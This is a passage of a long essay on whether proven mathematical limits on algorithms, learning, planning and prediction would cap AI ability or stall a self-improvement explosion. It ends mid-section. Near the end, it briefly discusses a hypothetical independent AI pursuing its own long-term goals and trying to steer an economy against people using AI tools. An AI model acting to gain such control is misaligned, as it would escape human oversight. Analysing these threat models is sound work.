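Before October 2026, most experts would have called the standard methods for 3SUM, shortest paths, integer multiplication and the Fourier transform essentially optimal. Their main evidence was that decades of attempts had failed to find anything with a better growth rate. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) cites a finding that improvements to algorithms had been steadily decreasing, as one would expect near a limit. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) published the post "When is it plausible that a result is optimal?" in *Computational Complexity* on 25 October, the day before OpenAI announced the refutation of ETH. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams had long doubted ETH, while Paturi was surprised by its refutation.

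But experts also sometimes overestimated what was possible. Those who expected matrix multiplication to take about n² steps were too optimistic. At n = 10,000, they hoped for a further tenfold gain that does not exist. Many also doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, which turned out to be true and sets limits on approximation if P differs from NP.

The errors also look smaller when measured by running time. These results don't yet let anyone solve a practical 3-SAT problem or multiply a practical matrix faster. So experts who agree that a method is near-optimal may be wrong about growth rates and still be roughly right about inputs of ordinary size. This somewhat supports the idea that heavily studied algorithms are close to optimal, but it applies best to problems with exact definitions and decades of attention. Chess had both, and its programs were still at least 100 times less efficient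 than they could have been.

A lower bound for one operation also doesn't set a lower bound for AI as a whole. Even if no method can multiply matrices much faster than current ones, a designer can build a network that needs fewer or smaller multiplications, or replace some of them with another kind of step, as Brunborg did with the table of common phrases in the NanoGPT competition.

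## Limits on learning

A designer can replace one operation with another, but any generally capable AI has to learn. Mathematicians have proved limits on how few examples a learner can need, what it can learn in a reasonable time, and how simple it can be. These results support the argument's third premise only if the limits are near human level. A limit far above that level would leave AI plenty of room to improve, and no limit can be below it, because people already learn that well.

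### How many examples a learner needs

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of successful learning that allows for bad luck and small mistakes. A learner is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if it has at least a 1 − δ probability of finding a rule that is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases.

The number of examples this takes depends on how rich the set of possible rules is. The standard measure of this richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. If every rule about mushrooms has the form "poisonous if the cap is wider than x", d is 1, because no such rule can label one mushroom poisonous and another with a wider cap safe. If the rules allow any combination of answers for 1,000 species, d is 1,000.

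When ε and δ are small, every learner needs at least

(d − 1) ÷ (32 × ε)

examples in the worst case. The worst case is a world in which most of the information is in rare cases. Suppose that 90% of the mushrooms a forager finds belong to one familiar species, and the rest come equally often from 1,000 others. The forager learns whether a species is poisonous on first finding it and has to guess about the rest. Half of those guesses are right, so getting the error down to 1% means having found 80% of the rare species, which takes about 16,000 mushrooms. (The general bound gives only 3,100.) If the rare species make up just 1% of what grows, reaching an error of 0.1% takes ten times as many.

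Prior knowledge reduces these numbers. If the 1,000 species belong to 20 equally common genera, and the forager knows that all the species in a genus are alike, d falls to 20 and about 320 mushrooms are enough. More generally, if the right rule is on a list of N rules, a learner that picks any rule consistent with its examples needs at most

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

of them. Every yes-or-no fact that halves the list in advance lowers this figure by 69 examples when ε is 1%.

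Applied naively to the brain, the lower bound requires far more examples than a person ever gets. A network's VC dimension is typically at least roughly equal to its number of adjustable connections. With 10¹⁴ synapses and an error of 10%, the bound is about 3 × 10¹³ examples, but a person who gets one example a second has only about 10⁹ after 30 years. People learn anyway, so either their inborn assumptions rule out most of what their synapses could represent, or the problems they face are much easier than the worst case. The same is true of artificial networks, many of which are large enough to memorise random labels but still learn general rules from real ones. The bound cannot show that brains are near the limit, because they appear to learn from about 30,000 times fewer examples than it requires.

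### Why each improvement takes so much more data

In practice, the error of neural networks falls as a power of the amount of data. In the formula DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla, the error due to limited data is proportional to 1 ÷ D^0.28, where D is the number of tokens. Halving this error takes about 12 times as much data (2^(1/0.28)), and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as much. Under the PAC bound, with d fixed, halving the error takes only twice as many examples.

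Several theories try to explain where the exponent comes from. Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) considers a learner that only memorises, like the forager. Suppose the i-th most common species makes up a share of all mushrooms proportional to 1 ÷ i^1.39. After D mushrooms, the forager has probably met every species that makes up more than about 1/D of the total, and the other species together make up a share proportional to 1 ÷ D^0.28. In this theory, progress slows because the remaining mistakes concern rarer and rarer things.

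Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan instead proposed in 2020 that a network fills in the gaps between the examples it has seen. If the examples vary along k independent dimensions, halving the gaps takes 2^k times as many examples, which is 16 times as many for four dimensions and about 1,000 times as many for ten.

On either theory, the exponent depends on the data and on how the learner generalises. A forager who knew about genera would have a different learning curve from one who memorised species. Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that, in theory, a learner that could pick the most informative examples would improve much faster than any power law allows. They got part of that benefit in experiments with image networks, but attempts to choose better data for small language models have had weaker results so far.

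AI systems can also produce their own training examples, but each example needs a correct answer. Chen and colleagues report that training on self-generated data works in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but works less well in areas where nothing can check them.

None of this suggests a barrier near human level. In a 2022 experiment, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token of a text than even a fairly small version of GPT-3. Language models had passed humans at the task the formula describes, and they kept improving as developers added data. Each improvement takes more data than the last, which is a good reason to expect slower progress from larger collections of text alone. But this applies to only one way of learning, and people evidently learn from far less data.

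### What a learner cannot work out in time

Having enough data is not always sufficient, because finding the rule may take too much computation. Michael Kearns and Valiant proved this in 1989 for a large family of rules by using public-key cryptography. In such a system, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. Their argument runs as follows:

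1. Decryption is a rule that turns a scrambled message into a readable one. For simplicity, suppose the message is a single bit. With the secret key, the rule is easy to carry out.
2. Anyone can produce examples of the rule by choosing a bit, encrypting it with the published key and writing down the pair.
3. Suppose that some efficient learner could learn the rule from such examples, even if it did only slightly better than guessing.
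4. An eavesdropper could then train the learner on home-made examples and use it to get information about other people's messages.
5. The system would therefore not be secure. If it is secure, no such learner exists.

The only shortage here is computation. A secret key of 2,048 bits allows 2^2048 possible rules, so by the formula for a list of N rules, about 142,000 examples would be enough to reach 99% accuracy. A learner with unlimited time could try every key. Kearns and Valiant showed that neural networks with only a few layers can compute such rules, so a rule may be impossible to learn efficiently even if a small network can compute it.

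Another set of results concerns statistical-query learners. Kearns defined these as learners that can request averages over all the examples but have no access to individual ones. For instance, a learner can request how often the label is 1 when the first bit is 1. Each answer is accurate to within some tolerance τ. The usual method for training a neural network is similar, because it adjusts the connections according to an error averaged over many examples.

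This kind of learner cannot feasibly learn parity. Suppose 100 switches control a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of the switches in a secret group are on. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible groups. Any two of them predict the same state of the lamp for exactly half of all switch settings, so a guess that is nearly the right group predicts the lamp no better than one that is completely wrong. An average accurate to within τ can therefore rule out at most about 1/τ² groups. If τ is one in a million, each question rules out at most about 10¹² groups, and the learner needs about 10¹⁸ questions.

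Yet someone who looks at individual examples can solve the puzzle easily. Each setting of the switches gives one equation about which switches belong to the group, and slightly more than 100 random settings are usually enough to determine the group. School algebra then finds it in about a million steps. This lower bound, like the one for sorting, applies only to a restricted kind of method. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that even neural-network training can avoid it in principle, if the network adjusts itself after single examples and does so precisely enough. More practically, a current AI system can write a short program that does the algebra.

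### Whether nature contains such rules

Ciphers are hard to learn because people design them to be. Changing one bit of a cipher's input changes about half of its output. Small changes have much smaller effects on most things that people and animals need to predict. A slightly larger stone falls in much the same way, and a cat seen from a slightly different angle still looks like a cat.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect living things to be learnable. Valiant later modelled evolution as a learning process that uses only each variant's average performance. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that this process is equivalent to a form of statistical-query learning. In this model, evolution cannot produce a mechanism that computes a large parity. Nobody has proved that the rest of nature has no unlearnable rules, and some may be hidden in chemistry or physics.

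Where such rules do occur, they are no easier for people to learn than for AI systems. No one has learned to read well-encrypted messages by studying enough of them. Cryptographic limits therefore restrict what an AI system can learn, but they don't set the limit at human ability. There may be a great deal that people can't learn but a better efficient learner could.

### Whether the 2026 results weaken these proofs

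The algebra that solves the switch puzzle stops working if some of the equations are slightly wrong, because each step combines the errors. Cryptographers call the problem of recovering a secret from many slightly wrong equations "learning with errors". It is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and it is the basis of much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. In 2006, Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used lattices to prove that learners cannot efficiently find a region enclosed by many flat surfaces, even though a two-layer network can represent one.

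In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption faster. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* lists Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two structured versions of learning with errors, among the affected problems. When these problems are scaled up in a certain way, the time the algorithm needs grows only quasi-polynomially, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. The attack is impractical at the sizes now in use. Root.cz cites an estimate by a review group of cryptographers that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of the US standards.

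The learning proofs still hold despite this attack, for two reasons. First, proofs like Klivans and Sherstov's use lattices without the extra structure, and according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic's other three papers increased its confidence in those lattices. Second, the attack needs a large quantum computer, while AI systems learn on ordinary chips. IT之家's *松口气* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better way to attack the main lattice systems with ordinary computers.

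In August, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) made a more sweeping claim, presenting a method that would solve learning with errors itself in polynomial time on a quantum computer. Other researchers then published a theorem that the approach cannot work, and Simon posted a revised version in October. Even if Simon is right, the proofs would fail only for learners that use quantum computers. Kearns and Valiant's original proofs, which relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, have had that weakness since 1994, when Peter Shor discovered a fast quantum method for factoring.

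The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matters even less here. Kearns and Valiant need only assume that breaking a cipher takes more than polynomial time, and the new 3-SAT algorithms still take far longer than that. Some proofs about how long it takes to find small decision trees, which classify cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, assumed a version of the hypothesis and have lost that support. The bound for parity doesn't rely on any unproved hypothesis, so neither development affects it.

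The episode does show that such limits are provisional. The review group expects the lattice attack to improve soon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Anyone who treats a cryptographic assumption as a permanent limit on AI is assuming that AI systems will not break it.

### How simple a powerful learner can be

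Some people hope for a master algorithm, a short, general method that could learn almost anything from data. If one exists and AI researchers have missed it, finding it might cause the kind of sudden jump that Cannell considers unlikely. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved a limit on how short such a method can be.

Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. The theorem is that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

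K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant. The proof takes three steps:

1. Given any predictor p, write a program that asks p for its next prediction and outputs the opposite, forever. The resulting sequence makes p wrong every time.
2. This program consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p.
3. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have a complexity above n. So p must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

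The bound is nearly exact, because Legg describes a predictor that learns every sequence of up to 1,000 bits and is itself only about 1,021 bits long, plus a constant.

The theorem rules out a short method that learns everything, but what short methods can still learn is more important. A predictor that always answers 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated its beginning. Legg also proves that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose n-th term, for all large n, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute. If the world's regularities are easier to compute than that, one short algorithm can learn them all.

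This predictor is too slow to use in practice, however. To predict the term after the first 100, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, which can take about 10⁶¹ steps in total. The proof by contradiction also works when complexity includes running time, so every fast predictor fails on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to compute than its predictions. A learner that is both fast and widely capable probably has to contain a lot of specific knowledge about the world. This makes a sudden jump in AI ability from one elegant discovery somewhat less likely. It does not limit AI to human level, because the brain's inborn learning method has to fit in the genome, while a designer can write a longer method or have another AI system learn one.

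Legg also uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that above some complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity, even though such predictors exist. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes self-improving designs that search through possible replacements for their own code and adopt one only if they can prove it is better. Such a system could not prove that a replacement has this very general learning ability. It could still prove narrower claims, or test the replacement on real tasks as AI developers do now.

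### A proof that machines cannot learn to behave like people

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove, using complexity theory, that nobody can feasibly create a system with human-like cognition by training it on data about human behaviour. It concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

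Their proof gives an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, every advantage. She has perfect data, consisting of situations and what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented. Her program has to fit in a given amount of memory. It doesn't need to imitate people well, but only to choose a human-like action slightly more often than chance would:

Pr[A(s) is human-like] ≥ (number of human-like actions ÷ number of possible actions) + ε(n).

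A(s) is what the program does in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than polynomially. With situations of 1,000 bits, for example, a margin of one in a million could count as success. The method is also allowed to fail most of the time.

The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which one receives strings of bits that each have a label of 0 or 1. One of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program always gives the label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling which is the case is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

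1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has an efficient learning method.
2. Give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new strings, and repeat the whole process many times to allow for bad luck.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there is almost certainly no such program.
5. This solves Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible if the problem is intractable. So Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist.

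Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in the second step. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies the method to strings and labels that may come from any source an efficient program can sample. A method could work very well on people and fail on those strings and labels. The proof establishes that no efficient method can learn every rule that looks learnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

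Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that machines can't learn to classify those photographs, although they have done so since 2012. It would even show that machines can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The mistake resembles assuming that a particular 3-SAT problem is hard because the hardest 3-SAT problems are.

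Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since an engineer with messy data would be worse off than Dr Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that they made her task easier in some ways but harder in another, because she has to cope with whatever data she gets. A repaired proof would have to describe human behaviour exactly in mathematical terms and show that no method with suitable built-in assumptions can learn it. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour.

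A defender could reply that human behaviour includes every kind of rule, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that people actually carry out arbitrary algorithms. The task may also become much easier if the data include the working on paper. In the switch puzzle, for example, a learner that sees a running tally after each switch has only simple steps to learn. If the data leave out both the working and the secret key, the task is impossible, but people cannot do it either, because they need to be given the key to decrypt a message.

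Human learners make the original claim even harder to accept. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thinking is a form of computation, and their theorem is meant to cover every learning method. Children learn to speak and behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, with limited computing power. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, no child could do this.

Children might escape the theorem's limit if evolution built in most of what they need, but a machine could start with similar assumptions, and the theorem applies even to learners that have them. Evolution also had to find those assumptions with finite resources. It may have succeeded by luck, since it was not aiming at human behaviour and any capable animal would have sufficed. AI developers do not have to aim at human behaviour either. A system can prove theorems or design chips without making the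 mistakes a person would make, so even a valid proof about human-likeness would not establish much about ability. To show that machines cannot surpass human ability, a proof would have to identify some resource or starting knowledge that brains have and machines cannot get.

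## Limits on planning and prediction

An agent that has learned how the world works still has to search among possible plans and predict where each would lead. Mathematicians have proved limits on both search and prediction. Some sceptics of an intelligence explosion conclude from these limits that even a far more intelligent agent would act only slightly better than people do.

### How hard planning is in theory

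The simplest standard model of planning, STRIPS, dates from 1971. It describes the world as a list of facts that are each true or false. An action has preconditions, such as "the robot has the key", and postconditions, such as "the door is unlocked". In STRIPS, the planner has complete information, every action works, and only the planner's actions change the world.

Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one PSPACE-complete problem would yield one for every problem in PSPACE, including all of NP.

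Planning seems harder than 3-SAT because plans can be extremely long. A world with 100 facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them, so even reading it could take too long. A planner can still find out whether a plan exists without using much memory:

1. To find out whether state A can lead to state Z within 1,024 steps, pick a possible halfway state M.
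2. Check whether A can lead to M within 512 steps and M to Z within 512, using the same method for each half.
3. If either check fails, forget M and try another state.

This takes ten rounds of halving, so the planner has to remember only about ten halfway states at once, though it may try a vast number of them. Bylander proved that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE by turning the steps of a computer with limited memory into actions. A perfect planner could then work out the result of any computation such a computer can do.

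Planning can be hard even when each action is simple. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) disproves a conjecture of Bylander's by showing that planning stays PSPACE-complete even if each action changes one fact and depends on at most two. If each action changes one fact and never requires a fact to be false, however, Bylander's algorithm finds a plan in polynomial time. Rearranging stacks of blocks is nearly a problem of this kind, since one can always put every block on the table and then build the new stacks. But finding the shortest way to do it is NP-hard.

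Other models add chance and hidden information. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) found that when outcomes involve chance but the planner can always see the current state, planning takes time polynomial in the number of states. However, a world described by 100 true-or-false facts has too many states to list.

| Planning problem | Difficulty | Unproved assumption behind the difficulty |
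|---|---|---|
| Known facts, reliable actions | PSPACE-complete | P differs from PSPACE |
| Chance, with every state listed and visible | polynomial | – |
| Chance, partial view, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | P differs from PSPACE |
| Several cooperating agents, each with its own partial view | more than polynomial | none |
| Chance, partial view, unlimited number of steps | undecidable | none |
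| Chess on an n × n board, without a draw rule | exponential | none |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan has more than a given chance of success. An algorithm can still give useful answers in particular cases. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* makes this point about the best-known undecidable problem, telling whether a program will ever stop. A checking program that may answer "don't know" can still be right about many programs.

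None of the results in the table relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation in October 2026 did not affect them. The new algorithms speed up the search for short plans, which is in NP, but by far too little to matter. P and PSPACE could still be equal, though hardly any complexity theorist expects it.

### What the chess theorem assumes

The lower bound for chess is unconditional, like the one for sorting. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that finding the winner on an n × n board takes exponential time. According to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, each side in their version has one king, and the numbers of other pieces grow with the board. The game can start from any arrangement of pieces.

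Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, describe how much the difficulty of chess depends on its rules. If a game is drawn after a polynomial number of moves without a capture or a pawn move, chess is only PSPACE-complete. If players may never repeat a position, chess becomes harder than the original version because they have to keep track of the whole game history. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein also suspected that the positions in their proof would be hard to reach from any reasonable starting position.

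The theorem does not apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 game, which has a finite number of positions. Fraenkel uses nim to point out that a huge number of positions does not by itself make a game hard. In nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. Even moderately large versions allow more moves than chess, but nim has a simple winning method. The player writes the pile sizes in binary and always leaves an even number of 1s in every column. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the winning move is to take two from the first pile, which leaves 001, 100 and 101.

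### How much further brute force can see

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for chess, so a program without good judgement has to try moves and replies. If each position allows 35 moves, looking d moves ahead means examining 35^d positions, where a move by either player counts as one. A million times more computation therefore adds

log(1,000,000) ÷ log(35) ≈ 3.9 moves.

Pruning helps because one good reply is enough to reject a bad move. If taking a pawn lets the opponent capture the queen, the program needn't examine the opponent's other replies. In the ideal case, where the program always tries the best move first, searching d moves ahead requires examining only about 2 × 35^(d/2) positions, and a millionfold increase in computation lets it search about eight moves further.

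| Moves ahead | Positions without pruning | Positions with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 billion |

A typical game lasts about 80 moves, so seeing eight moves further is a modest gain. It can still decide who wins, because a player who sees that much further than an otherwise equal opponent will spot traps the opponent misses. The calculation shows that brute force has steeply diminishing returns in depth, but it doesn't show that the extra depth is worth little.

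### Chess without search

A player with good judgement needs much less search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play using judgement alone. They had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position from ten million online games between people. This produced 15 billion estimates and would have taken one computer about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the estimates.

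During a game, the network rates each legal move, and the program plays the highest-rated one without looking ahead to the opponent's replies. Nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network could not have relied on memory. Its rating was 2,895 in fast online games against people but only 2,299 against other programs, where the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data reached about 2,710.

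In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think that calling such networks "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence. Ratings from fast online games are much higher than those from ordinary tournaments, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. They know of only one other match against a person, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), in which a network won all five games against a player rated just over 2,100.

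Later networks play at least as well with far less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that treats each square as a separate item and learns relationships between squares, such as being a rook's move apart.

| Network | Rating against other programs | FLOP per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | 427 billion |
| Chessformer, choosing a move directly | 2,374 | 7.6 billion |
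| Chessformer, rating the result of every legal move | 2,466 | 152 billion |

The version of Chessformer that needs the least computation uses 56 times less than the 2024 network. Search still adds a lot to good judgement. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, the rating of an older network from the Leela Chess Zero project rose from 2,292 to 2,858 when it could explore 400 continuations before moving.

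These networks may also look ahead internally to some extent. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that one of them represents its own future moves, and that a similar network often finds a winning move in its middle layers, then replaces it with a safer one in its last layers. They trained Chessformer further by having it play itself without search, which raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% and left its playing strength about the same or slightly higher. Training on puzzles alone improved puzzle-solving more but lowered its rating by about 260 points, so getting better at finding forced wins doesn't necessarily make a network better at chess.

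Learned judgement lets a program do much of the search once, in advance, and reuse the results in every later game. But Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that when a program can see only part of the situation, even unlimited preparation most likely cannot let it make perfect decisions quickly in every case. The chess networks, though, can beat most people without playing perfectly.

The 2024 network can also be roughly compared with the brain. If Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is right, a person who thinks for three seconds uses 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 7,000 times as much as the network uses for a move. Much of a player's brain is doing other things, and the comparison leaves out training. Still, it suggests that the brain is far from optimal at fast chess, even though chess is exponentially hard in theory.

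A worst-case theorem applies to both a grandmaster and a computer, and it doesn't show which is closer to the limit. Since Fraenkel and Lichtenstein published their proof, computers have gone from losing to strong players to beating every human, without solving chess. The result for cooperating agents applies to human committees as well as teams of AI systems, but copies of an AI system that shared everything they saw would face the easier problem of a single planner.

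### Why small errors ruin long forecasts

Chess programs at least know exactly what each move does. Outside games, a planner also has to predict events, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every T days, then

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t ÷ T).

Measuring the starting point a million times more accurately extends the forecast by log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 doubling times. Extending it by another 20 would require measuring the starting point a million times more accurately again.

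Jeffrey Heninger of the research organisation AI Impacts used pinball to illustrate the limits on prediction in 2023. Each time the ball bounces between round bumpers, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows to about 2 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is enough to make the next bounce unpredictable. Nobody can measure a ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so no intelligence could predict its path much beyond 12 bounces.

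In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger applies the argument to people. Some of the brain's activity seems to be chaotic, so even a superintelligent AI could not always predict exactly what someone will do. A plan that depends on a long chain of exact predictions about people would probably fail, even if the planner were very intelligent. This does not rule out an AI that predicts much better than people can. Chaos also leaves many averages predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer on average than January.

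### What AI has added to weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied example. Errors in large weather patterns double in roughly a day and a half, so making the starting data ten times more accurate should extend forecasts by about five days. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found the same five-day gain in detailed simulations in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They estimated that forecasts at the time were useful up to about ten days ahead.

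At that rate a millionfold improvement would add 30 days, but the true gain is probably much smaller. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster in smaller movements of air. An error in a small eddy spreads to eddies twice the size, then to those twice as large again, and so on up to whole storms. Suppose that the last of these steps takes five days and that each step takes only 63% as long as the next one up. The total is then

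5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … = 13.5 days,

no matter how tiny the eddy where the error began. In this model even nearly perfect measurements could not extend forecasts much beyond two weeks.

AI has improved weather forecasts and greatly reduced the computing they require, without clearly moving this limit. In *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2024), Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GenCast, which produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. It beat the leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 measures. For tropical cyclone tracks one to four days ahead, its advantage was equivalent to about 12 hours of extra warning.

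*Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) challenges the two-week limit. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting data for DeepMind's earlier GraphCast model until its forecasts were as accurate as possible, and the forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. But they made the adjustments using the weather that followed, which a real forecaster cannot know in advance. The adjustments also partly made up for GraphCast's faults, since the same starting data reduced another AI model's errors by at most 21%.

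AI models may also misrepresent the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that one AI weather model did not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. A forecaster who trusted the model would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

### Whether bounded prediction means a modest advantage

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses limits on prediction to argue against an intelligence explosion. Becoming more intelligent includes becoming better at predicting, and Benthall lists four things that could improve an agent's predictions:

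- **Accuracy:** the agent can update its beliefs more exactly, but no better than perfectly.
- **Speed:** it can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior beliefs:** it can start with better assumptions, but it has no way to choose them intelligently without evidence.
- **Data:** it can learn more, with no fixed limit, but must get the data from the outside world.

An agent that only rewrites its own code would therefore soon run out of improvements and need new hardware or data. Benthall admits the argument is not decisive.

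The main weakness of Benthall's argument is that we can infer little about the range just above human ability from a bound that holds in the limit. A mould colony and a nuclear explosion both stop growing eventually, but at very different sizes. The experiment with tilted patterns and decks of cards showed that people are far from perfect at updating their beliefs. Even when hardware speed is fixed, the number of steps needed depends on the method, as Chessformer shows. Better assumptions can help too. Monroe and colleagues found that a network with the geometry of the board built in could match a plainer design with about 60% of the computation. Benthall could answer that such knowledge came from data in the first place, but an AI system can get a lot more out of data that people have already collected.

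The need for new data is a stronger objection where experiments are slow. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of choosing a productive one is

β + (1 − β) × r.

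With r at 10%, a researcher with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the better researcher progresses 4.8 times as fast. This advantage is at most ninefold (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare good hypotheses are. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect researcher took about 95 times longer to finish when each test took 100 times as long.

The ninefold ceiling depends entirely on the value of β for a person. If it is 0.001, the ceiling is 900-fold. In the model, intelligence also affects only the choice of which hypothesis to test, but a clever researcher may design an experiment that tests many at once or find the answer in old results. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

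The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"* (2022) that extra thinking power helps less as the time horizon grows, because the world is too unpredictable for long plans to work as intended. In weather forecasting, for example, halving the starting error lets a forecaster predict a day and a half further ahead, which helps a lot with a three-day forecast but not with a three-month one. They expect AI to excel at tasks with short horizons, such as writing software, and think human leaders could use these systems as tools to stay competitive with an AI that pursued its own long-term goals.

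Evidence about business leaders fits their view. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018) that the typical head of a large Swedish company had scored in the top 17% of men on a cognitive test at 18. That score is high, but well below what we would expect if the cleverest men got these jobs. However, a superintelligent AI might differ from all of these men far more than they differ from one another.

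A long project also rarely requires a long forecast. A pinball player cannot predict the next 13 bounces, but can catch the ball on a flipper and aim again. Someone who makes slightly better decisions each week can get far ahead without looking more than a week ahead. If a company's decisions gain it 1% on its rival each week, and the gains compound, its lead grows about 180-fold in ten years (1.01⁵²⁰). Real advantages seldom compound so neatly, because competitors copy what works.

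Chaos can even make steering easier, since a small push may have a large effect. In the 1980s NASA engineers redirected an ageing spacecraft to a comet that wasn't part of its original mission. They used small engine burns and repeated passes of the Moon to change its path far more than its remaining fuel could have done directly. This worked because they could track the spacecraft closely and predict the effect of each burn. An AI trying to steer an economy would need similarly good information and enough control to act on it. People with capable AI tools could also adapt from week to week, so an independent AI's gain from steering would depend on how much faster or better it could adapt than they could.

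## Whether self-improvement can run away beneath a ceiling

The argument's last premise, that AI can improve itself through software only as far as software can still be improved, is almost true by definition. But the conclusion that self-improvement would soon stall also depends on how much improvement is still possible and how quickly AI systems could achieve it.

### How progress can speed up

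Forethought models the process with a standard equation from the economics of research:

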